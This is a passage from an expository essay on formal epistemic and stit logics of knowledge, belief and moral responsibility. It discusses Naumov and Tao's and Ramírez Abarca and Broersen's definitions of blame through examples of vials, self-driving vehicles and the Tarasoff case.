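# Knowledge, belief and responsibility when agents act on probable facts

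## What do knowledge, belief and responsibility mean in a formal model?

An agent is a person, or anything else that chooses among actions. Holding an agent morally responsible for an outcome means considering it appropriate to praise or blame the agent for that outcome. Philosophers usually require that the agent had some control over what happened and was aware, in some sense, of what it was doing. They call the second requirement the epistemic condition.

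Most of the difficulty lies in the words "in some sense". Agents rarely act on certainties. A nurse gives an injection from a vial with the right label, or a driver pulls out because the road looks clear, and nearly always things go well. When they go badly, it matters whether the epistemic condition requires knowledge, belief or some degree of probability, because the same nurse may meet one of these standards and fail another. Logicians and computer scientists have built models that define each of these exactly, so that one can work out who counts as responsible and which definition that verdict depends on.

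### States an agent cannot tell apart

The models come from epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge and belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), the field's modern form goes back to work by Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951 and to Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Hintikka described what an agent knows in terms of the possibilities that its information leaves open.

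A model starts with a set of possible states (logicians often say "worlds"). Each state settles every question that matters to the problem, and exactly one of them is actual. The model then needs a relation that links each state to the states the agent cannot tell apart from it. Given these two ingredients, one clause defines knowledge:

*The agent knows that p in a state if and only if p is true in every state that the agent cannot distinguish from it.*

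The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Zoe, who can hear her yard but not see it. Her hen clucks all the time and the dog never barks. Suppose the yard holds the hen and no dog. Zoe cannot distinguish this state from the one with both animals. She knows there is a hen because both states include one, but she does not know whether there is a dog because only one state does.

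Kp means "the agent knows that p". No agent can distinguish the actual state from itself, so the relation always links the actual state to itself. If Kp holds, then p is true in every state on the agent's list of indistinguishable states. That list includes the actual state, so p is true. Logicians call the principle that Kp implies p axiom T. It makes knowledge factive, meaning that an agent can know only what is true. The proof depends only on the actual state being on the list, regardless of how confident or careful the agent is.

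Belief, written Bp, is defined by the same clause with a different relation, which links each state to the states that fit what the agent believes there. The actual state need not be among them. If Zoe is convinced that the yard has no dog while one sits there silently, every state that fits her beliefs lacks a dog, but the actual state has one, so Axiom T fails for belief.

Under the remaining axiom, D (consistency), an agent that believes p does not believe not-p. This requires the relation to link every state to at least one state. Since p and not-p cannot both be true in that linked state, the agent cannot believe both. If a state were linked to no states, every statement would count as true in all its linked states because there would be no counterexample, and the agent would believe everything, including contradictions.

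The usual logic of knowledge is S5 and the usual logic of belief is KD45. S5 contains T and two principles of self-knowledge: if an agent knows something, it knows that it knows it, and if it does not know something, it knows that it does not. KD45 contains D instead of T, and the matching two principles for belief. In both logics, the agent also knows or believes every logical consequence of what it knows or believes, which is not true of any real person.

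### Belief as probability

Neither clause says how sure the agent is. For that, a model gives each state a probability, and the probability of a statement is the total for the states in which it is true. If the agent can already rule some states out, its probabilities are conditional on the ones that remain. Two notions of belief follow:

- *Full belief* in p means giving p probability 1.
- *Threshold belief* in p means giving p a probability above some fixed level below 1, such as 0.85.

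The vocabulary varies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* uses "full belief" for any all-or-nothing belief, and treats its identification with probability 1 as one theory among several. Probability 1 is a demanding standard for belief. The entry reports Roorda's objection that someone who gives probability 1 to the statement that Millard Fillmore was the thirteenth US president should accept a bet that wins a dollar if he was and loses a million if he was not, yet many people who believe the statement would decline the bet.

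Threshold belief avoids this, but it does not obey the ordinary rules for operators like K and B. Van Eijck and Renne (2014) show this in *Belief as Willingness to Bet*, where they treat belief as probability above a fixed level. Suppose an agent has two vials, each with an independent probability of 0.9 of holding medicine. At a threshold of 0.85, the agent believes that the first holds medicine and believes that the second does. The probability that both do is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so it does not believe that both do, although KD45 would require it to. If the threshold is at least one half, the agent cannot believe both a statement and its negation. Van Eijck and Renne point out that this can happen at lower thresholds. With a threshold of 0.4, for example, an agent believes that a fair coin will land heads and also believes that it will not.

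### One vial, two states

The three attitudes can differ, as in the case of a vial labelled as medicine. In one state, to which the agent gives probability 0.9, the vial holds medicine. In the other, with probability 0.1, someone has filled it with poison. The agent cannot tell the two states apart. Let p be "the vial holds medicine".

| | Medicine state (0.9) | Poison state (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
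| Is p true? | yes | no |
| Does the agent know p? | no | no |
| Does it believe p at threshold 0.85? | yes | yes |
| Does it fully believe p? | no | no |

In the poison state, the agent does not know p, because p is false in one of the two states it cannot distinguish, namely the actual one. It mistakenly believes p at threshold 0.85, because it assigns p a probability of 0.9, but it does not fully believe p, which would require a probability of 1.

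The medicine column is odder because the agent has a true belief on good grounds but does not have knowledge in the model, since the poison state is still possible for all it knows. People ordinarily also think that true belief is not enough for knowledge. In an example from the textbook *Logic 2*, someone looks at the only real barn in a valley full of fakes and believes, truly and with good reason, that it is a barn. Intuitively, she does not know it, and one common explanation is that she could easily have been wrong.

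But the formal standard is much stricter than the everyday one. Most people would say that a nurse who has read a correct label knows what is in the vial. In the model, the nurse knows this only if the modeller leaves out the poison state or the nurse has some way to exclude it. A perfectly reliable test strip would make the two states distinguishable. After the test, the nurse would know p in the medicine state and not-p in the poison state. Whether an agent counts as knowing something therefore depends in large part on which states the modeller included.

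In *The Relationship Between Knowledge, Belief, and Certainty*, Halpern (2013) proved that full belief, meaning belief with probability 1, obeys exactly the axioms of KD45, so it can be false, but only in states to which the agent gave probability 0. If every state has positive probability, the logic becomes S5, and full belief cannot be false. In the vial model as it stands, the agent can give p probability 1 only if p is true in both states, so full belief and knowledge coincide.

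A false full belief requires different probabilities. Suppose the agent gives the medicine state probability 1 and the poison state probability 0, but the vial holds poison. The agent then fully believes p but does not know it, because p is false. A theory of responsibility based on knowledge and one based on full belief can disagree about such cases, which arise only when an agent gives probability 0 to the actual state. Van Eijck and Renne exclude states with probability 0 from their models, so they can use "knows" for probability 1.

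The altered vial also raises some doubt about S5. The agent is certain that the vial holds medicine, but it cannot distinguish the two states and does not know p in either of them. By the clause for knowledge, it therefore knows that it does not know p. People who are firmly mistaken hardly ever know that they lack knowledge. *Logic 2* uses people with misleading evidence as a counterexample to this part of S5, because they are unaware that they do not know.

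One possible repair to the model, adding the principle that an agent believes it knows whatever it believes, would make false belief impossible. Suppose the agent believes p, and so believes that it knows p. Its beliefs are consistent, so it does not believe that it does not know p. Whatever it knows it also believes, so it does not know that it does not know p. But in S5 an agent that lacks knowledge always knows that it lacks it, so the agent must know p. Every belief is then knowledge. Kraus and Lehmann stated this result in 1986, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Models that pair S5 with KD45 therefore have to leave the principle out and accept agents that, somewhat unrealistically, always know what they don't know.

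### Causing, seeing to it, being able to prevent it

A formal model of responsibility must include actions as well as states. The agent can either give the patient the vial or withhold it, and a colleague with an antidote may or may not use it. Poison kills the patient unless the colleague uses the antidote, medicine cures the patient, and a patient who gets nothing stays ill but lives. Suppose the vial holds poison, the agent gives it, the colleague does nothing, and the patient dies.

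The agent caused the death in the everyday sense that its act helped to bring it about. In "stit" logic (short for "seeing to it that"), an agent sees to an outcome if its own choice makes the outcome certain, whatever others do. The agent did not *see to it* that the patient died, because the colleague could still have saved the patient. Without the colleague, the agent's choice would have made the death certain.

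Whether the agent could have prevented the death is a separate question. It could have, with or without the colleague, by withholding the vial. If withholding would also have killed the patient, and there were no colleague, the agent would have seen to a death that it had no way to prevent. Formal theories divide at this point. Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, note that earlier logics counted an agent responsible when its action led unavoidably to the outcome. Their own definition belongs to the other family, which requires that the outcome occurred and that the agent had a strategy to prevent it. The name for this second relation is counterfactual responsibility. (They add that the agent must have known the strategy.)

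In *A Stit Logic of Responsibility*, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2022) distinguish three categories of responsibility. An agent is causally responsible for an outcome if it saw to that outcome, informationally responsible if it did so knowingly, and motivationally responsible if it did so intentionally. With no colleague present, the agent with the poisoned vial is causally but not informationally responsible for the death, because it cannot rule out the medicine state, in which the same act cures.

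Each category also has a passive form, for omissions. In the causal case, the formula is true when the outcome occurred and the agent did not see to it that it would not occur. The second condition is redundant, because if the outcome occurred, nobody's choice had made its absence certain. The formula is therefore true of every agent and every fact, including bystanders who could have done nothing. The step from responsibility to blame corrects this, because there Ramírez Abarca and Broersen bring in what the agent ought to have done. In this family of logics, an agent objectively ought to see to something only if it can, so the ability to prevent the harm matters again.

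### Blame, timing and excuses

Responsibility and blame are different, even when the same people receive both. Someone can be responsible for a good outcome, which earns praise, or for a harm that nobody should hold against them. Blame also requires a judgment that the agent fell short of some standard.

The timing of the judgment also matters. Leaving the colleague aside, four courses of events are possible before the agent chooses, since the vial may hold medicine or poison and the agent may give or withhold it. Once the agent is giving the vial, it knows that it is doing so, and two courses remain. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen call these two stages of information *ex ante* and *ex interim*. Afterwards, the patient has either recovered or died. A judgment based only on the agent's information before the outcome must be the same whether the vial holds medicine or poison, because the agent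 has the same information in both cases. Only the result can make the verdicts differ. Naumov and Tao combine the two standpoints in one definition, testing the agent's knowledge before the act and assigning blame only after the outcome.

An agent who did cause harm can offer a justification or an excuse. A justification shows that the act was right, all things considered, as when a surgeon amputates a leg to save a life. An excuse concedes that the act was not right but gives a fact that removes or reduces the blame. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, describe an anaesthetist whose patient has just eaten. The chart wrongly records an empty stomach, she gives the anaesthetic, and the patient dies. They hold her causally responsible but not culpable, because she acted on a false but justified belief.

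Her belief was justified, but whether her *act* was justified depends on whether the facts or her evidence determine which acts are right. If the facts do, she did the wrong thing but has an excuse. If her evidence does, she did the right thing and needs no excuse. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen use a separate "ought" for each standard, so their logic can express both answers.

Because these concepts are so similar, papers often use the same word for different things. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen define responsibility as the relation that makes an agent open to blame or praise. Naumov and Tao call an agent "blamable" for an outcome if the outcome occurred and the agent knew how to prevent it. The outcome need not be bad, so a nurse who knows that the vial holds medicine, and gives it, is blamable in their sense for the patient's recovery.

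From here on, "responsible" describes a relation between an agent and an outcome. The relation can be causal, seeing to it, or counterfactual, and the kind is named where it matters. "Blame" means the adverse judgment on the agent, which an excuse can remove without removing the responsibility. In these terms, Naumov and Tao's "blamable" means that the agent is counterfactually responsible for the outcome and knew how to prevent it.

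## Must an agent have known how to prevent the outcome?

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt named the principle of alternative possibilities, which holds that people are morally responsible for their acts only if they "could have done otherwise". Writers on moral responsibility had long relied on this assumption, but Frankfurt criticised it, using coercion as one of his cases. Logicians have still built on the principle, since "could have done otherwise" is easy to express in a game where agents choose among actions.

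*Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) gives a simple formal version. In it, "blamable" means only counterfactually responsible, meaning that the outcome occurred and the agent had a strategy to prevent it. The paper applies this definition to a shooting in California in July 2018, in which a four-year-old boy accidentally killed his two-year-old cousin and the police arrested her grandfather, partly for child endangerment. In the model, the grandfather can hide the gun, in which case the girl lives, or leave it exposed, in which case she may live or die. Leaving it exposed did not make her death certain, so he did not see to it that she died. He is still counterfactually responsible, because hiding the gun would have prevented her death.

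This definition has no condition about knowledge. None is needed in this model because there is only one starting state, so the grandfather knows which state he is in. The definition becomes much less attractive when an agent does not know which state it is in.

### A truck without brakes

Naumov and Tao show this with a traffic accident. A self-driving truck's brakes fail as it approaches an intersection where it must yield to a car. The truck flashes its lights and radios a distress signal to other self-driving vehicles. The driver of the car sees the lights and notices that the truck is not slowing down, but she has no radio and cannot tell exactly how fast the truck is going. She can slow down or speed up.

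| | Truck is fast | Truck is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Car slows down | no collision | collision |
| Car speeds up | collision | no collision |

Suppose the truck is slow, she slows down, and they collide. She had an action that would have prevented the collision, so she is counterfactually responsible for it. Naumov and Tao doubt that a court would hold her responsible, and they change the definition so that she is not blamable.

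In their games a *play* consists of an initial state α, an action for every agent (δ), and an outcome ω. A *coalition* C is any set of agents, including a set of one. The formula B_C φ means "C is blamable for φ", and its truth clause is as follows:

*B_C φ is true in a play (α, δ, ω) if and only if φ is true in that play, and C has a combination of actions s such that φ is false in every play that starts from a state C cannot distinguish from α and in which the members of C do what s prescribes.*

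The clause places no limit on what everyone else does, so s must work whatever the other agents choose and however chance turns out.

The driver cannot tell whether the truck is slow or fast, so both columns of the table count for her. Slowing down leads to a collision if the truck is slow, and speeding up leads to one if it is fast, so she did not know how to prevent a collision and is not blamable. A self-driving car that receives the truck's exact speed can rule out the left-hand column, where the truck is fast, and speeding up prevents a collision in the remaining column. If this car slows down and they collide, it is blamable, even though the driver is not blamable for the same act and the same crash in the same state.

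Only what the agent knew before acting counts, so a murderer who never learns that the victim died is still blamable for the death.

### The axioms

Naumov and Tao prove that their axioms generate exactly the formulas that are true in every play of every such game. The Truth axiom, B_C φ → φ, holds because the clause for B_C φ requires φ to be true. A driver who guesses and happens to miss the truck therefore cannot be blamed for a collision, and holding agents responsible for the risk alone requires a different operator.

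None to Blame, ¬B_∅ φ, means that the empty coalition is not blamable for anything. It has no members, so it has no choices to make and cannot tell any states apart. It would therefore know how to prevent φ only if φ were false in every play of the game. But it can be blamable for φ only in a play where φ is true.

Joint Responsibility concerns two coalitions, C and D, with no members in common. Suppose C cannot rule out being blamable for φ, and D cannot rule out being blamable for ψ. If at least one of φ and ψ turns out to be true, C and D together are blamable for "φ or ψ". The proof combines the two coalitions' strategies. If C cannot rule out being blamable for φ, it must have an action that prevents φ in every state it considers possible. Likewise, D must have one that prevents ψ. If both coalitions take those actions, neither φ nor ψ happens.

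Under the axiom, a group can be blamable even if one of its members did nothing wrong. Suppose a pharmacist picks the drug and a nurse measures the dose, and each knows how to do their own job correctly. If the pharmacist sends the wrong drug and the nurse measures the dose correctly, the two are still blamable as a pair for "the patient got the wrong drug or the wrong dose".

Blame for Known Cause is the formula K_C(φ → ψ) → (B_C ψ → (φ → B_C φ)). If C knows that φ implies ψ, is blamable for ψ, and φ is true, then C is blamable for φ, because whatever prevents ψ also prevents anything that implies ψ. The word "cause" is a little misleading, because φ can be an effect. For example, "the collision injured a pedestrian" implies "there was a collision", so a self-driving car that is blamable for the collision is also blamable for the injury, even if nobody could have expected a pedestrian there.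 An agent does not need to have foreseen the particular harm, as long as it knew how to avoid something that the harm entails.

Under another axiom, Knowledge of Fairness, an agent that is blamable for φ knew before it acted that it would be blamable if φ came true.

### What the driver did know

The driver knew that she had a saving action, because in each state one of her two options works, but she did not know which one it was. If she had also been unable to rule out a truck so fast that it would hit her whatever she did, she would have had a saving action without knowing it. Naumov and Tao (2020), in *An Epistemic Logic of Blameworthiness*, describe an agent that could have prevented an outcome but did not know how as "responsible, but not blamable".

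They separate blame from regret in a similar way. An agent regrets an outcome if it knows afterwards that the outcome occurred and how the agent could have prevented it. If the driver finds out after the crash that the truck was slow, she has reason to regret slowing down, but she is still not blamable.

She also knew that slowing down might lead to a collision. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, base a different notion, agentive responsibility, on this kind of awareness. It requires an agent to know that its actions will, or in some cases may, be causally responsible for the outcome. In their example, an autonomous vehicle reaches a junction without knowing whether a second vehicle has already crossed. The second vehicle has not crossed, both vehicles move, and they collide. The first vehicle is passively responsible, meaning that it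 could have prevented the collision by acting differently, given the same starting state and the same actions by the other vehicle.

For passive responsibility, the agent only has to regard the outcome as possible. But agents in this model know what every combination of actions leads to, and they never exclude the actual state, so whatever happens was possible as far as they knew. The extra condition therefore excludes nobody, and agentive passive responsibility is the same as causal passive responsibility. Parker and colleagues write that it would be more intuitive to require that the outcome was "reasonably likely", but their model has no probabilities.

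The two definitions agree about the junction, because the first vehicle could have ensured there was no collision by staying where it was. They disagree about the truck. The driver is agentively responsible by Parker and colleagues' standard, because speeding up would have prevented a collision that she knew slowing down might cause, but she is not blamable by Naumov and Tao's. Most real decisions under risk fall between the first standard, which requires only that harm was possible and so excuses no one who could have prevented it, and the second, which requires knowledge of how to prevent it and so excuses everyone who had no perfectly safe option.

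An agent may also know that its act will bring about the outcome. Naumov and Tao (2023), in *Counterfactual and Seeing-to-it Responsibilities in Strategic Games*, use an execution by shooting to compare this with knowing how to prevent the outcome. A single executioner satisfies both conditions. In a firing squad with only live rounds, no shooter can prevent the death alone, so none is "counterfactually responsible" (their later term for "blamable"). But each shooter knows that the shot will result in death and so knowingly sees to it.

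Now suppose that at least one rifle holds a blank and the shooters do not know which. No shooter knows that firing will kill, so nobody knowingly sees to the death. Nobody is blamable either. Even if only one rifle is live and its holder could have prevented the death by not firing, the holder did not know that. Naumov and Tao quote a 1947 US procedure that called for eight rifles, one to three of them loaded with blanks. Each shooter's rifle therefore had a 62.5% to 87.5% chance of being live, which was not enough for either kind of responsibility.

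In *Two Forms of Responsibility in Strategic Games*, Naumov and Tao also prove that one can define being blamable in terms of knowingly seeing to something, but not the other way round. An agent is blamable for φ exactly when φ is true and the agent knowingly saw to it that it did not knowingly see to not-φ. This works because, by their definition, an agent sees to something only if, as far as it knew, things might have gone otherwise. Here the alternative is the action that would certainly have prevented φ.

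### What a group knows

To apply the clause to coalitions, we need to define what a group knows. Naumov and Tao use distributed knowledge, which is roughly what the members would know if they pooled their information. If one member can rule out a state, the group counts as having ruled it out.

Naumov and Tao illustrate this with four vehicles at an intersection. A self-driving car loses its brakes and is about to hit a self-driving truck. They could avoid each other if the car sped up and the truck slowed down. But to do this safely, the car needs to know the exact speed of a third vehicle, and the truck needs to know the exact speed of a fourth. Because buildings block their views, each can measure only the speed the other needs. Neither knows how to prevent a crash, but together they do, so the pair is blamable if they crash.

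This verdict seems reasonable because the two vehicles can communicate by radio, but the clause does not require communication. Suppose the driver in the original example does not know the truck's speed but has a passenger who has seen it on a phone. The passenger cannot act and does not realise that the speed matters. Together, they know enough to rule out the fast truck, and they have a joint action that prevents the collision, in which the driver speeds up. The pair is therefore blamable, although neither is blamable alone and neither had any reason to ask or tell the other. A modeller could treat speaking up as an earlier move, but these games have only one round.

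Under the original definition, any coalition that contains a blamable coalition is also blamable, so all four vehicles together are blamable for the crash. Naumov and Tao at first defended this by pointing to ordinary usage. A headline can blame millennials for the decline of American cheese even if some millennials like it. The 2020 version adds the condition that no smaller part of the coalition knew how to prevent the outcome, so the group of four is no longer blamable.

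More than one coalition can be minimal in this sense. In an example from Halpern that Naumov and Tao turn into a game, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, either company alone could have saved them, so each is blamable separately. If it takes 80, only A could have saved them alone. If it takes 50, neither could have, so the minimal coalition is the pair. The condition does not help the driver and her passenger, because neither of them knew how to prevent the collision without the other.

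### Knowing how someone else could have prevented it

*Duty to Warn in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2020) defines a form of blame for agents like the passenger, who knew something that would have helped the driver. Coalition C is blamable for not warning coalition D about φ if φ is true and D had a combination of actions that prevents φ in every state that C cannot distinguish from the actual one. C must therefore have known how D could prevent φ, whether or not D knew. If C and D are the same coalition, this is the ordinary definition.

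Their example is the murder of Tatiana Tarasoff in October 1969 by Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, who had been in therapy at the university's hospital. In the model, Poddar's depression peaks in either October or November, and Tatiana's parents can take her on holiday in one of those months. She survives if they choose the month when it peaks. They do not know which month that is, so they are not blamable for her death, just as the driver is not blamable for the collision. The university knows that the peak is in October and is blamable for not warning them.

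The real case was less certain than Naumov and Tao's model. They write that the university could *estimate* when an attack might come, but in their model it knows the month for certain. In the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the parents alleged that Poddar had told his therapist two months before the killing that he would kill a girl when she came home from Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana. The campus police detained him briefly and released him because he seemed rational, and nobody warned the parents.

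Professional associations told the court that therapists cannot reliably predict violence and are wrong more often than right. The court accepted that prediction is difficult but did not think this removed the duty to protect the victim. It reasoned that the lives warnings might save justified the risk of giving unnecessary ones. It held that if a therapist determines that a patient presents a serious danger of violence, or should have determined it by the standards of the profession, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, for example by giving a warning. The court allowed the parents to amend their claim against the therapists on this basis.

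The court requires much less knowledge than the logic does. Its duty applies to a therapist who thinks violence is likely but is not certain, and even to one who misses a danger that a competent colleague would have noticed. In the logic, these therapists may not be blamable, because they may not know of an action that is sure to save the victim. But the court is stricter about who can be held responsible. It based the duty on the relationship between therapist and patient, and it found no such relationship between Poddar and the police who released him. In the logic, anyone with the right knowledge is blamable, including a stranger who has no way to reach the parents. The model does not include warning as an action, so it cannot show whether the university could have warned anyone.

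### Outcomes for which nobody is responsible

If not knowing how to prevent an outcome excuses everyone who could have prevented it, there may be nobody left to hold responsible. Naumov and Tao (2025) study such responsibility gaps in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, where a gap is an outcome of a collective decision for which no single agent is responsible.

Responsibility gaps can occur even when everyone is fully informed. To launch a Minuteman missile, the US President must authorise the launch and two officers must turn their keys at the same time. If the missile is launched, all three are responsible, because each could have stopped it. If it is not launched, none of them is responsible, because none could have guaranteed a launch alone.

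For yes-or-no decisions with full information, Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure has no gaps if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship". This means that every possible course of the decision passes through a point where one agent can guarantee either outcome. For example, a dean can either decide a question or refer it to a committee. Whatever the committee decides, the dean could have decided the opposite, and so is responsible.

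Ignorance creates further responsibility gaps, as when people draw straws. Alice holds a long straw and a short one, and Bob picks one without knowing which is which. Bob counts as a dictator if there is no knowledge condition, because he could have taken either straw however they were arranged. Adding the condition means he is not responsible for the result, because he did not know which straw to pick. Alice does not control which one he picks, so she is not responsible either, and no one is responsible whichever straw is drawn.

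When a decision takes several steps and the agent will forget something along the way, we need to ask what it means to know how. Naumov and Tao describe an agent that knows where it is and can take a step that will leave it unable to tell which of two situations it is in. No single action is right in both, but in the situation it will really be in, every action leads to a point where its confusion ends and it knows how to reach Yes. Under the usual definition, the agent did not know how to reach Yes, because no one action works in both situations. Naumov and Tao think that it did, because it could have taken the step, done anything, and then reached Yes once its confusion ended. They therefore add a rule that an agent need not know what to do at a point where every action will work. The rule seems unnecessary for agents with perfect memory, but it could matter for a jury that a judge has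 told to ignore some testimony.

The exact match between gap-free procedures and elected dictatorships no longer holds when agents have imperfect information. A procedure is gap-free if, on every possible course, some agent at some point knows how to guarantee Yes and how to guarantee No. Some gap-free procedures do not meet this condition, but every gap-free procedure meets a weaker one, under which the agent must know how to guarantee one answer and be able to guarantee the other, perhaps without knowing how.

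The weaker condition can still leave gaps in responsibility. Suppose Alice and Bob draw straws to settle a tied election, and Bob also has the option of conceding. He knows how to lose. He is also able to win, but he doesn't know which straw to pick. If he wins, he is responsible, since he could have conceded. If he loses, nobody is responsible, because nobody knew how to make him win. All these results apply only to decisions with two possible answers. With three possible answers, one agent might be able to prevent each particular answer without being able to guarantee any of them.

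### A driver who is 99% sure

Naumov and Tao's examples do not include the main difficulty with requiring knowledge, which is an inference from their definition. Suppose the driver without a radio has watched the truck for a few seconds and is 99% sure that it is slow. The probability of a collision is 1% if she speeds up and 99% if she slows down. She slows down, the truck is slow, and they collide.

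According to the definition, she is not blamable, because she did not know how to prevent the collision. Speeding up would cause a collision if the truck was fast, which she could not exclude, and slowing down would cause one if it was slow. The clause does not use probabilities, so she would not be blamable even if she had been 99.9999% sure that the truck was slow.

Now suppose she has a third option, pulling off the road, which is safe however fast the truck is going. She is again 99% sure that the truck is slow, but this time she speeds up, and the truck turns out to be fast. She knew how to prevent the collision, by pulling off the road, so she is blamable. Under the definition, she is therefore blamable for taking a 1% risk when she had a certain escape, but not for taking a 99% risk when she had no certain escape. The first verdict is defensible if pulling off the road would have been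 no trouble. But the definition also ignores how burdensome a precaution is. If the model started earlier in the day and included staying at home as an option, she would be blamable for any collision.

A defender of the definition could reply that the model should leave out the state in which the truck is fast. In everyday speech, a driver who is 99% sure that the truck is slow, and is right, may well count as knowing it. Without the fast state, the driver knows that speeding up is safe, so she is blamable for slowing down. This verdict is right, but it depends on treating 99% as certainty, and the modeller then has to decide whether 95% or 90% would also be enough. The reply also fails in the one case in a hundred in which the truck is fast. A driver who speeds up in that case is confident but mistaken, and the model cannot describe her, because it leaves out the state she is in and because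 nobody can know something false.

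## What changes when belief takes the place of knowledge?

The confident driver who speeds up and hits a fast truck has a false belief, which is a reason to rewrite the definitions with belief in place of knowledge. An agent that knows it is killing someone is in fact killing someone, but if it only believes so, the supposed victim may be unharmed. A definition based on belief therefore has to require harm as a separate condition or leave it out.

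### Three categories, two forms

The logician Jan Broersen based his distinction between causal, informational and motivational responsibility on the grades of guilty mind (*mens rea*) in criminal law. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen express it with three operators. [α]φ means that agent α sees to it that φ, K[α]φ means that α knows this, and I[α]φ means that α intends it. Each category of responsibility has an active form for contributions and a passive form for omissions.

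| | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | [α]φ | φ ∧ ¬[α]¬φ |
| Informational | K[α]φ | φ ∧ K¬[α]¬φ |
| Motivational | I[α]φ | φ ∧ I¬[α]¬φ |

The active informational formula reads "α knows that α sees to it that φ". Broersen (2009), in *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'*, gives an example in which it is false. A train passenger carries a deadly infectious disease without knowing it, sits down beside a stranger and infects him. She is causally responsible because she saw to it that he caught the disease and she could have sat elsewhere, but she is not informationally responsible because she did not know she was infecting him.

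Ramírez Abarca and Broersen state that the active form implies the passive form in every row. This is right for the first two rows. Knowledge is factive, so K[α]φ implies [α]φ, which implies φ. Nobody can make both φ and its opposite certain, so the agent also knows that it is not preventing φ. The implication fails in the third row because intention is not factive. An assassin who pulls the trigger of an unloaded gun intends to see to a death, but nobody dies, so I[α]φ is true and the passive formula, which includes φ, is false.

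*A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) closes this gap by adding K[α]φ to the motivational formula. That creates a different problem. Suppose the assassin is unsure whether the gun is loaded, and it is. She causes a death she intended, but she is not motivationally responsible for it because she did not know she would cause it.

The same paper also requires that the agent had an alternative. For causal responsibility, the agent must have had an option that would have prevented φ. For the other two categories, it must have known how to prevent φ. The passive informational form then amounts to Naumov and Tao's condition for being blamable, plus the condition that the agent knew its act was not preventing φ. The two definitions give different results for the driver who could have pulled off the road but sped up and hit a fast truck. She is blamable under Naumov and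 Tao's definition. Under Ramírez Abarca's she is only causally responsible, because she did not know that speeding up would fail to prevent the collision; it would have worked if the truck had been slow.

### Grades of guilty mind

Broersen turns the legal grades into different kinds of obligation. His logic marks some outcomes as violations. If φ is what the law demands, for example that a patient survives, the agent commits a violation:

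- under strict liability, if it does not see to it that φ;
- under recklessness, if it does not knowingly see to it that φ;
- under an intermediate grade, if it knows that it is not seeing to it that φ;
- under the grade "knowingly", if it knowingly sees to it that φ is false.

Broersen starts from American legal categories, which do not include the intermediate grade. He found it by working through the possible formulas. It applies to a nurse who gives a patient a vial she knows holds poison while a colleague stands by with an antidote. She knows her act does not make survival certain, but she does not know that the patient will die.

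The recklessness formula is very demanding. If the nurse's vial has a 0.1 chance of holding poison and no colleague is present, she is reckless to give it, whatever it holds. If it holds poison, she also violates strict liability. If it holds medicine, she satisfies strict liability because she sees to it that the patient survives, but she is still reckless because she does not do so knowingly. Recklessness is stricter than strict liability in Broersen's formulas, because knowingly seeing to something implies seeing to it, although he describes strict liability as the strictest grade. The recklessness formula also does not depend on probabilities, so the nurse would be just as reckless if the chance of poison were one in a million.

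Belief seems better suited to recklessness, since a reckless agent is aware of a risk without being certain of the harm. Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *Logics of Responsibility*, proposes a formula for recklessness with four conditions. The agent believes that it ought to see to it that φ. It does θ. Doing θ in fact rules out φ. The agent believes it possible that φ will be false if it does θ.

The last condition is meant to capture awareness of the risk, but it is too weak. In this logic, "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false, so the condition holds for anyone who believes they could have refrained from θ. The infected passenger believes that she could have sat elsewhere and that she ought not to infect anyone. She therefore meets all four conditions and counts as reckless, although she did not suspect she was ill. One could exclude her by requiring that the agent assigned some probability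 to states in which θ leads to the harm.

### Believing that one is causing harm

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen mention that belief can replace knowledge in informational responsibility, but they do not work out the consequences. The active formula becomes B[α]φ, where B is full belief, or probability 1. Suppose an agent gives a patient a vial and nobody else can intervene, and let φ mean that the patient dies. Belief and fact can combine in four ways.

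| | Act: [α]φ | Knowledge: K[α]φ | Belief: B[α]φ | Act and belief: [α]φ ∧ B[α]φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes it is poison, and it is | true | depends | true | true |
| Believes it is poison, but it is medicine | false | false | true | false |
| Does not believe it is poison, but it is | true | false | false | false |
| Does not believe it is poison, and it is not | false | false | false | false |

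In the first row, the knowledge formula is true only if the agent can rule out the state in which the vial holds medicine. A poisoner who is correctly certain that the vial holds poison, but has not tested it, may not know that she is killing the patient. Belief is the better criterion here, since few people would hold her less responsible because she skipped the test.

The belief formula is true of the failed poisoner in the second row, although the patient recovers. A criminal court may convict her of an attempt, but there is no death for her to be responsible for. A theorist who uses B[α]φ must either accept that an agent can be responsible for an outcome that does not occur or add the outcome as a separate condition.

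One argument for accepting it is that the poisoners in the first two rows made the same choice with the same belief, and only the contents of the vial differed. *A stit Logic Analysis of Morally Lucky and Legally Lucky Action Outcomes* (Broersen, 2014) gives a similar example, in which two men each drink ten beers and drive home carefully, knowing that they are taking a risk. After a kilometre, the police stop one of them and fine him 300 euros. The other kills a pedestrian after the same distance, and a court convicts him of involuntary manslaughter. Broersen holds that their moral responsibility is the same and that only their legal responsibility differs.

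Adding φ to B[α]φ is not enough to express responsibility for an actual death. Suppose the failed poisoner gives the patient the harmless vial, and an hour later someone else kills the patient. Then φ ∧ B[α]φ is true, because the patient died and the poisoner believed she was causing the death, but she had nothing to do with it. The formula must include [α]φ, as in the last column of the table. The passive form doesn't have this problem because it already contains φ, and if φ is true, an agent who believes she is not preventing it is right.

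Ramírez Abarca adds [α]φ and a third condition, that the agent believed it was possible to prevent φ. This differs from the knowledge version in two ways.

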